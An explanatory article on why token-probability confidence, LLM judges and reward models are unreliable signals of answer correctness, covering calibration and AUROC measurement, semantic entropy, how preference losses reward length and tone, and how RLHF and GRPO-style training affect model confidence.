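# Why token probabilities, LLM judges and reward models fail as signals of whether an answer is correct

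## The three signals and how their quality is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random, so the same question can get a different answer on each run. Developers use this variation by asking the model the same question many times, for example 64, and keeping one of the answers. Choosing is easy with an answer key, but outside benchmarks there is usually no key, so developers need another way to choose. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer has the same problem.

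A correctness signal is any score or verdict that people use to decide whether an answer is right without checking it directly. Three are common. Token confidence is computed from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer while writing it. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. A reward model is trained to score answers.

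Accuracy depends heavily on how one answer is chosen from several. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and sampled 32 answers to each from a small model of about a billion parameters. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time. Majority vote, which returns the most common answer and needs no signal, was right 45.5% of the time. A perfect signal would have reached 77.2%, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 32. This share is called pass@k (here pass@32), and *FUSE* (2026) points out that computing it requires the answer key. Keeping the highest-scoring of N answers is called best-of-N, and a signal is useful there only if it beats majority vote.

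Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that using majority vote to raise the open model Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68% to 82% on a competition mathematics set required 511 extra answers per question and 100 million extra tokens.

### Token confidence

The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens already written. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

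$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Every extra token can only lower this number. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 each give an answer with probability 0.35, while a hundred give about 0.00003. The longer answer is more than ten thousand times less likely, even though every token in both answers has the same probability. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by $T$, which gives the mean log-probability. Exponentiating this gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty measures, uses the name perplexity for the negative of the mean log-probability. Elsewhere, perplexity usually means the exponential of that quantity, which ranks answers in the same order.

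Token entropy takes in the whole distribution at a step, including the tokens the model did not draw:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69; if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. Low average entropy over an answer counts as high confidence. Entropy and log-probability can disagree, because when the model samples an unlikely token from a sharply peaked distribution, the log-probability drops but the entropy stays low.

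Fu and colleagues also use self-certainty, one of many variants, which is the negative average log-probability of the top few tokens at each step. It rises when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities and large negative logarithms. They also score only the last 2,048 tokens of an answer, or only its least confident stretch, since averaging over a long run of easy tokens can hide the one step where the reasoning went wrong.

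*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) observes that token probabilities are the only confidence signal that exists by construction. A statement such as "I am 80% sure" exists only if someone prompts for it. One hybrid, called P(True), prompts the model to mark its own finished answer 0 or 1 and uses the probability of the 1 as the signal. Because that probability belongs to a judgement made after the answer, P(True) is closer to an LLM judge than to the answer's own token probabilities.

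### LLM judges

The prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) became a template for using LLMs as judges. The pairwise prompt gives the judge a question and two answers, and instructs it to ignore the answers' order and length and to write a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Another prompt instructs the judge to rate a single answer from 1 to 10.

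Some judge prompts include the correct answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this reference-based form as $v=\text{LLM}(q,r,c)$, where $q$ is the question, $r$ the reference answer, $c$ the candidate answer and $v$ the verdict. Reference-free judging leaves out $r$. A reference-based judge has to decide whether two answers agree, while a reference-free judge has to solve the problem, find the error in someone else's solution, or go by how the text reads. Good results for reference-based judges are therefore weak evidence about reference-free ones, and someone with 64 answers and no answer key can only use a reference-free judge.

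A judge may not make good use of a reference included in its prompt. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found only modest gains from earlier prompts that supplied a reference with little guidance, and introduced new ones that explain how to compare the outputs with it. One of them has the judge choose the output closer to the reference.

### Reward models

The standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people chose one answer ($y_c$) and rejected the other ($y_r$). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the loss for one pair in a line:

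$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that people would choose $y_c$, and training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

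The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Because both answers in a pair share a prompt, the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3.1 is therefore not a probability, and the loss doesn't ensure that 3.1 on one question means more than 2.4 on another.

Other reward models target correctness more directly. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled right or wrong, and at each token it estimates the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Generative reward models write their verdict as text, often with reasons. They overlap with LLM judges, and some are ordinary language models further trained to judge.

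Developers use reward models to train language models as well as to pick answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write answers that score well on a reward model fitted to human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known final number or running software tests.

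### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if its numbers match observed frequencies: of the answers that receive 80%, 80% are right. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

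The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

Discrimination is a signal's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its numerical scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) credits this interpretation to Hanley and McNeil (1982). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

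Suppose a model gives ten answers and seven are right. If every answer scores 0.7, the scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21, but the AUROC is 0.5 because they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose each right answer scores 0.99 and each wrong one 0.95. A cutoff at 0.97 separates them perfectly, so the AUROC is 1, but the ECE and Brier score are both worse than before. Mean confidence is 0.978 against an accuracy of 0.7, so the ECE is 0.278 if all ten answers share a bin. It is 0.292 if the two values fall into separate bins, a small instance of the dependence on binning that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticise. The Brier score is 0.27.

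For someone choosing between answers, poor ranking is a more serious defect than poor calibration. Given some labelled examples, a simple rescaling can correct the values of a score that ranks answers well, but no rescaling can help someone choose if the score is the same for every answer.

Papers use "calibration" both for how well confidence matches the frequency of correct answers and for how well scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses the word for ranking, while acknowledging the frequency sense. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a "Calibration-AUC" that is an AUROC, which measures ranking. A claim that a model is well calibrated may therefore refer to either property.

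When a model's confidence has a mid-range AUROC, withholding low-confidence answers to reduce errors can discard many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) finds that published AUROC values for factual question answering cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting that model's error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers discards 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is about 28%, and it drops below 5% only from 0.95 upward. Other score distributions with the same AUROC would give somewhat different figures.

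Many judges return only yes or no. Two rates describe them: the true positive rate, the share of correct answers they accept, and the true negative rate, the share of incorrect answers they reject. Some papers, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) among them, report the false positive rate instead, which is one minus the true negative rate. Either rate alone is easy to inflate. A judge that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, and on a test where 90% of the answers are right it agrees with the key 90% of the time. (How far to trust a "correct" verdict also depends on how many answers were right to begin with.)

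Accuracy can fall sharply even when both rates are fairly high. In the GSM8K experiment, flipping 10% of a perfect verifier's verdicts, which puts both rates at about 90%, cut best-of-32 accuracy from 77.2% to 53.1%. Flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%, well below plain majority vote. A verifier that checked only the answer's format got 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

### Pooled and within-question AUROC

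*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* distinguishes between using a score to choose the best of several answers to the same question and using it to decide, over many questions, which answers to give and which to replace with "I don't know". A score can do one well and be useless for the other. AUROC, as papers commonly report it, does not measure the two abilities separately, because it pools the answers to all questions before forming pairs.

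Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate the problem with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine of the answers to question A are right, and all ten receive a score of 1. One of the answers to question B is right, and all ten receive a score of 0. Pooling gives ten correct and ten incorrect answers, hence 100 pairs:

| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Higher score |
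|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 × 9 = 81 | correct answer |
| A | A | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie |
| B | B | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 | incorrect answer |

The 81 wins and half of the 18 ties add up to 90 out of 100 pairs, so pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within each question, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help anyone pick the right answer from ten answers to question B.

The general relation is a weighted average, which Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes as

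$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within part is 0.5 and the between part is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.9 again.

With only two questions, $\lambda$ is unusually large. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, on two competition mathematics sets and a set of graduate-level science questions, pairs from different questions made up 99.05% of the total on average, so $\lambda$ was about 0.0095. If a score went from chance to perfect ranking within every question, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.005. Pooled AUROC therefore barely reflects the ability that best-of-N depends on, which is ranking answers to the same question. One score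 in those experiments had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but a same-question AUROC of 0.583. In the common design with one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero and pooled AUROC does not measure same-question ranking at all.

A score can reach a high pooled AUROC without any access to the answer being scored. Bulut scored each of 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by the share of the other answers to the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other answer. The pooled AUROC was 0.873. The same confusion arises whenever a test set mixes easy and hard material. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total, and warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

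A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every easy answer and 0.05 to every hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, and its pooled AUROC is also 0.95 if there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions. But every answer to a given question gets the same score, so the score can't be used to choose between them. When the paper compared real confidence methods as weights in a vote among answers, the best-calibrated method helped least.

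The remedy is to measure the two abilities separately. For ranking answers within a question, Zhou and colleagues compute AUROC for each question and average the results with equal weight. (The within part of the formula instead weights each question by its number of pairs, so the two figures can differ a little.) For ranking across questions, they use a cross-question C-Index, which is the probability that, of two questions with different shares of correct answers, the one with the larger share also has the higher mean score. In the example of A and B, that index is 1. Within-question AUROC exists only for questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question in their data met this condition. In the other 425, the answers were all right or all wrong, so no signal could have changed the result by choosing among them.

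## What each signal is built to estimate

Pretraining fits a language model's token probabilities to the text in its training data. Preference training fits a reward model's scores to people's choices between answers, and an LLM judge's verdict is more generated text. None of these signals is defined in terms of correctness, though a signal can still track it closely in practice. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark for output length alone. But such a correlation can change sign. In the same experiments, a higher answer log-probability from the open model Qwen3-8B predicted a correct answer when the model answered directly, but a wrong one when it wrote out its reasoning first. Formal arguments can identify where a signal might fail, but its failure rate has to be measured.

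### The probability of a string and the probability of a claim

Suppose someone asks a model for the most populous nation in North America, and the model's probabilities are 0.25 for "United States", 0.20 for "USA", 0.15 for "United States of America", 0.30 for "Canada" and 0.10 for "Mexico". The right country has a total probability of 0.60, but the most probable string is "Canada". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect, in which different wordings of one answer compete for a fixed total of probability. In the paper's version of the question, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A." when that wording replaced "USA".

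Their remedy for multiple-choice questions divides each option's probability given the question by its probability after a generic lead-in without the question. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another school science set.

Holtzman and colleagues also ran a test that removed surface-form competition. In the COPA test, a model has to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed the sentences so that the model scored the same string ("the bar closed") after each option. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the original answer about 55 times less likely but left the reversed score unchanged. They conclude that surface-form competition is the main reason raw probability does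 worse than their remedy. The accuracy figures support this less well than the example does. Raw probability did better on the reversed test for four of eight model sizes, the same for one and worse for three, including the largest (83.6% reversed against 85.2% original), although the reversed sentences were also less natural.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that splitting probability among equivalent wordings can't change the model's choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. When the prompt listed the options and included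 two worked examples, instruction-tuned models met this condition on at least 95% of questions, so this kind of prompt nearly eliminates the problem for multiple choice. The same fix isn't available for open-ended answers, because they come with no list of options and a page of reasoning has an enormous number of equivalent wordings.

The usual reply for open-ended answers is to add up probability by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes entropy over the groups $c$ instead of the strings $s$:

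$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

In the example, the entropy is 1.54 over the five strings and 0.90 over the three countries. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Across 30 combinations of task and model, entropy over these groups had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. The grouping can also be wrong, as when it separated answers that gave a service's launch as 1998 from answers that gave it as 1 October 1998.

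Even with perfect grouping, semantic entropy measures whether repeated answers agree, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all mean the same thing as the first. Althoubi cites an AUROC of 0.46 for semantic entropy on these errors, against 0.88 on other errors. Much of this gap follows from the definition, because entropy is zero when every sample falls into one group, and no correct answer can score lower. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors and state that it doesn't help with systematic ones.

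Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3 at two sizes, with its reasoning mode on and off, and estimated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. That chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 (competition problems) and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options). The rise persisted on problems where both modes produced at least two wrong answers, so the model's lower error rate with reasoning on doesn't explain it.

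### Output frequency and confidence

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that even after answers are grouped by meaning, a group's probability should not be expected to equal its chance of being right if the model was trained to answer questions. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone has to predict each toss. Always predicting heads is right 70% of the time, while predicting heads on a random 70% of tosses is right only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the probability of the top answer towards 1, whereas a calibrated probability would be 0.7 in this example.

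The same applies to facts. If a model's best guess at someone's birth date has a 70% chance of being right, the model is most accurate if it always gives that date. How often it gives the date then doesn't measure how uncertain the date is. Wagner and Abend argue that output probabilities were never supposed to match the share of correct answers, in reply to researchers who call it a calibration failure when the probabilities are higher.

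Pretraining has a different target, the frequency of text. Matching that frequency would reproduce the coin's odds only if writers reported every toss faithfully, but they report selectively. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Later training moves towards prediction. Instruction tuning fits the model to helpful responses. In reinforcement learning, the model earns the most reward by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring response, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

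Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state a probability in its answer. The conflict with accuracy then disappears, because "70%" is the accurate thing to write. They concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities.

This argument is convincing against reading a token probability of 0.97 as a 97% chance of being right, but weaker against using token probabilities to rank answers. If training turned 0.7 into 0.97 and 0.55 into 0.90, the order would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. The ranking is lost only if every top answer reaches probability 1. The argument also depends on the training data. A model that learns from accurate records of outcomes, rather than people's best guesses, minimises its loss by matching the true odds.

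### One number from many tokens

An answer has hundreds of token probabilities, and any way of combining them can distort the result. Multiplying them penalises long answers, since 500 tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.007. The geometric mean removes that penalty but can hide a single bad step. Suppose one token in a 200-token answer decides whether the answer is right. If every token has probability 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.99, and if the deciding token's probability drops to 0.2, the mean only falls to 0.98.

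| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Geometric mean of the least probable fifth | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at 0.99 | 0.134 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 199 at 0.99, one decisive token at 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.982 | 0.951 | 0.2 |
| 200 at 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| 9 at 0.99, one rare but harmless word at 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.734 | 0.222 | 0.05 |

The product and the geometric mean both rank the answer with the doubtful decisive token above the one with 200 tokens at 0.98. Scoring only the least probable tokens reverses that order. *Back to Basics* (2026) takes roughly this approach, arguing that about 20% of positions substantially influence the rest of the reasoning, while at other positions the top token often has a probability above 0.9. But token probabilities alone don't identify which token decides the answer, and an improbable token may be unimportant. *Confidence-Based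 Response Abstinence* (2025) warns that one unusual word can lower the score of a whole response, and the last row of the table shows how much it can lower the score of a short one.

*MARS* (2024) points out that the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities isn't a probability. If a model can write four two-token answers, and every token has probability 0.5, each answer has probability 0.25 but a geometric mean of 0.5. The four means add up to 2 instead of 1.

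Dividing a score by length doesn't make it independent of length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how scores from the open model Llama 3.1 8B varied with output length. Longer outputs had lower total probability, as expected, but also lower average uncertainty per token, so the length-normalised score favoured them. In translation, quality hardly varied with length, so neither trend reflected a difference in quality. They correct for this by fitting a line to uncertainty against length and keeping only the deviation from it.

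In mathematics, a solution's length helps predict whether it is correct, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions and produce more errors. *TokUR* (2025) found that dividing the log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC on three mathematics sets, and that a score based on length alone was competitive. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), which studied translation and speech recognition, found that normalising by length helped in every case but one, probably because in long sentences it diluted the effect of a single token that signalled an error. So the best way to combine token probabilities depends on how length relates to errors in the task, which is hard to check without an answer key.

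### When checking is easier than solving

The case for LLM judges rests on the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Most computer scientists believe that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

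*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one for language models too, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and LLMs are aligned with most people. This reasoning doesn't support the assumption, because P ≠ NP is a conjecture about how the running time of algorithms grows with the size of the problem, not about whether a language model will notice an error in a text.

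Nor is checking always the easier task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that it depends on how many answers are right. If only one is, anyone who can solve the problem can check an answer by comparing it with their own, whereas someone who can only check would have to try candidates one at a time. If many answers are right, producing one may be trivial. Asked for two networks of points and lines that differ in structure, a solver can draw two with different numbers of lines. A checker has to handle whatever pair arrives, and no known method does this quickly for every pair. (The paper calls the checking problem NP-hard, which is more than anyone has proved.)

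Checking is reliably easy when the checker has something to check against. Factors are a short certificate, meaning a small piece of evidence that settles the matter. A tool that runs a program's tests can play the same role, and so can a reference answer, which, as *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) observes, means the verifier doesn't have to search. A judge given only "the answer is 204" has none of these. If the answer comes with reasoning, the judge can check each step, but its errors accumulate. A judge that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, will reject about a third of all correct 20-step solutions.

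Factual claims usually have no certificate to check, so the judge has to recognise the fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested how this ability develops. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that expressed them. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it, so checking was easier for a while. With too little training data, they could do neither. When the researchers changed a fact and continued training, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same stages in a parallel test on real data, and they didn't fully master winning lottery numbers, even for recent years.

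Checking an answer loses its advantage over producing one when the judge and the answerer lack the same knowledge. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defended its answer over several rounds against challenges from another. The verdicts were informative on graduate-level chemistry and physics but close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The paper attributes the near-chance result to the verifier's lack of knowledge.

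A judge is less reliable when it shares the answering model's mistake than when it only shares a gap in its knowledge. Suppose the judge is the same model and checks an answer by solving the problem again. If both attempts are wrong, it accepts the answer whenever they match. Althoubi estimated the probability of a match between two wrong attempts at about 0.51 on MATH-500 and 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond for the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on. These figures are not acceptance rates for judges in general, because a judge might read an argument more critically than it solves a problem. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers tend to accept solutions resembling their own, and that mathematics and logic are easier to verify than factual recall. On hard mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps,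 though a judge could match the rate of correct steps just by approving every step.

### What a preference loss rewards

For reward models the target can be read off the loss. Let $p$ be the share of people who choose answer A over answer B, and $d$ the amount by which A's score exceeds B's. The average loss and its slope are

$$L(d)=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),\qquad L'(d)=\sigma(d)-p$$

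A reward model's training loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=p$, where $d$ is the first answer's score minus the second's and $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first. With unlimited data and perfect training, the score gap therefore reflects people's preferences, and correctness affects it only as far as it influences those preferences. If 60% of people prefer a well-written wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the ideal reward model scores the wrong answer 0.41 points higher.

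Surface cues get into the score in the same way. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A model that gives both answers the same score has an average loss of 0.693. Adding 0.41 points to the longer answer lowers it to 0.673, so training will add them. The same holds for any feature $f$ of an answer. If training adds $w f$ to the existing score, the slope of the average loss at $w=0$ is

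$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(g))\,(f_c-f_r)\big]$$

where $g$ is the chosen answer's existing lead, and $f_c$ and $f_r$ are the feature's values in the chosen and rejected answers. The factor $1-\sigma(g)$ is near zero for pairs that the existing score already ranks correctly by a wide margin. On the remaining pairs, a feature that chosen answers have more of lowers the loss, whether it is sound reasoning, bullet points or a confident tone.

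Training can teach a reward model to favour longer answers even if it recognises every correct answer in its training data. Suppose half the pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and people always choose the right one. In the other half, both answers are right, and people choose the longer one 70% of the time. Scoring only correctness leaves the average loss on the second half at 0.693, while adding 0.85 points to the longer answer's score lowers it to 0.611. On a new question where the model can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, this bonus gives the longer answer the higher score.

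Different data would remove the incentive to reward length. Each pair would contain one right and one wrong answer, an answer key would pick the preferred one, and the right answer would be longer in exactly half the pairs at every level of difficulty. If the model can't yet tell right from wrong, a one-point bonus for length raises the average loss from 0.69 to 0.81, so training pushes the bonus back to zero. If the two answers in every pair were instead equally long, the bonus would cancel out of the loss, and training would leave any existing length bias in place.

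Balancing the data for length leaves tone and formatting unbalanced. Developers would have to balance every cue the model could use, and every combination of those cues. They also need an answer key, so they can build such data only for questions whose answers they can already check.

A reward model trained on correctness labels is trained to estimate the probability that an answer is right, rather than which answer people would choose, but it can still lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the label. On GSM8K, Vashurin and colleagues found that longer answers were less often correct. A reward model trained on such data can learn to favour short answers, which lowers the score of a correct answer when the problem needs a long solution.

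## Calibration measured in released models

Pretraining pushes a language model towards calibration about text. Suppose that after a certain kind of question a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, but in the training data "yes" follows only 60% of the time. The average loss on that word is 0.78. Lowering the probability of "yes" to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.67, so training will push the probability down. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so the probability of the token is the probability of the answer. If the answer letters in the training text are mostly correct, a model calibrated about text is also calibrated about answers.

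Early measurements fit this account. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the prompt had a suitable format.

For written-out answers, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and use each group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. They find that base models, which have had only pretraining, are well calibrated on this measure too. They propose that a base model can often predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide among meanings, so the incentive to match frequencies applies to meanings as well as to tokens. If so, calibration should fail where that prediction is hard, and in their experiments it does. Having the model write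 out its reasoning first breaks calibration, because the model can't predict which answer the reasoning will reach. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning also breaks it.

### Before and after RLHF

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. It plots accuracy against confidence on multiple-choice questions, so a perfectly calibrated model would follow the diagonal. GPT-4 is close to the diagonal before post-training and farther from it afterwards.

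Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, made the same comparison with the open model Llama-2-70B and found that RLHF generally worsened both calibration error and ranking. Like Wagner and Abend, they put this down to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for concentrating probability on the preferred answers. (Reward models can also favour confident wording, which adds to the problem.)

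They then tried asking the chat models for a number. The baseline was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, with another language model deciding which answers were equivalent. The alternative was a probability that the model wrote next to its answer. For Llama-2-70B-Chat the results were:

| Question set | ECE, share of samples | ECE, written number | Selective AUC, share of samples | Selective AUC, written number |
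|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.707 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.407 | 0.502 |

Selective AUC measures accuracy on the most confident answers as the share of questions answered grows, so higher is better. ECE here squares the gap in each bin, so the values can't be compared with those elsewhere. The written number looks better by ECE alone, with lower calibration error on all three sets, but on two of them it is worse at identifying which questions to answer. The same happens to a lesser degree with GPT-4 on TriviaQA, where ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024 and selective AUC fell from 0.950 to 0.937.

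### What RLVR does to confidence

Reasoning models also go through RLVR, often with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of answers to a question, gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and computes an advantage by comparing the reward with the group's mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}$$

If two of eight answers are right, GRPO gives the right ones an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. GRPO therefore gets no signal from questions on which a model confidently repeats the same mistake, even though those are where its confidence most needs to come down.

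Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this objective inherently produces overconfidence. Expected accuracy on a question is highest when all the probability is on correct solutions. Their proposition makes the stronger claim that all of it must be on one solution, but the proof covers only the corner cases, and two correct solutions at 0.5 each give the same expected accuracy. This concentration does no harm on a training question, because the favoured answer is right. But if the model has learned to produce sharply peaked distributions, it will be overconfident on new questions where its favoured answer is wrong.

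In one experiment, training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance between answers fell from 0.006 to 0.001. The published formula for this confidence is the plain product of token probabilities. That product could hardly average 0.88 over a solution of several hundred tokens, so the reported values are presumably normalised by length.

The paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which calls the damage to calibration severe. Averaged over five mathematics sets, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of the token probabilities improved from 0.31 to about 0.26. For two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, ECE improved in nine of ten comparisons, probably because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. Ranking got slightly worse, with average AUROC falling from about 0.78 to about 0.75.

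To isolate overconfidence, they also report a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the printed definition, this error is part of the ECE and can't exceed it, yet in the table it often does. They may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, overconfident answers have become more overconfident, while overall calibration has improved.

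All the RLVR experiments in this section use open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger commercial systems.

### The gradient conflict

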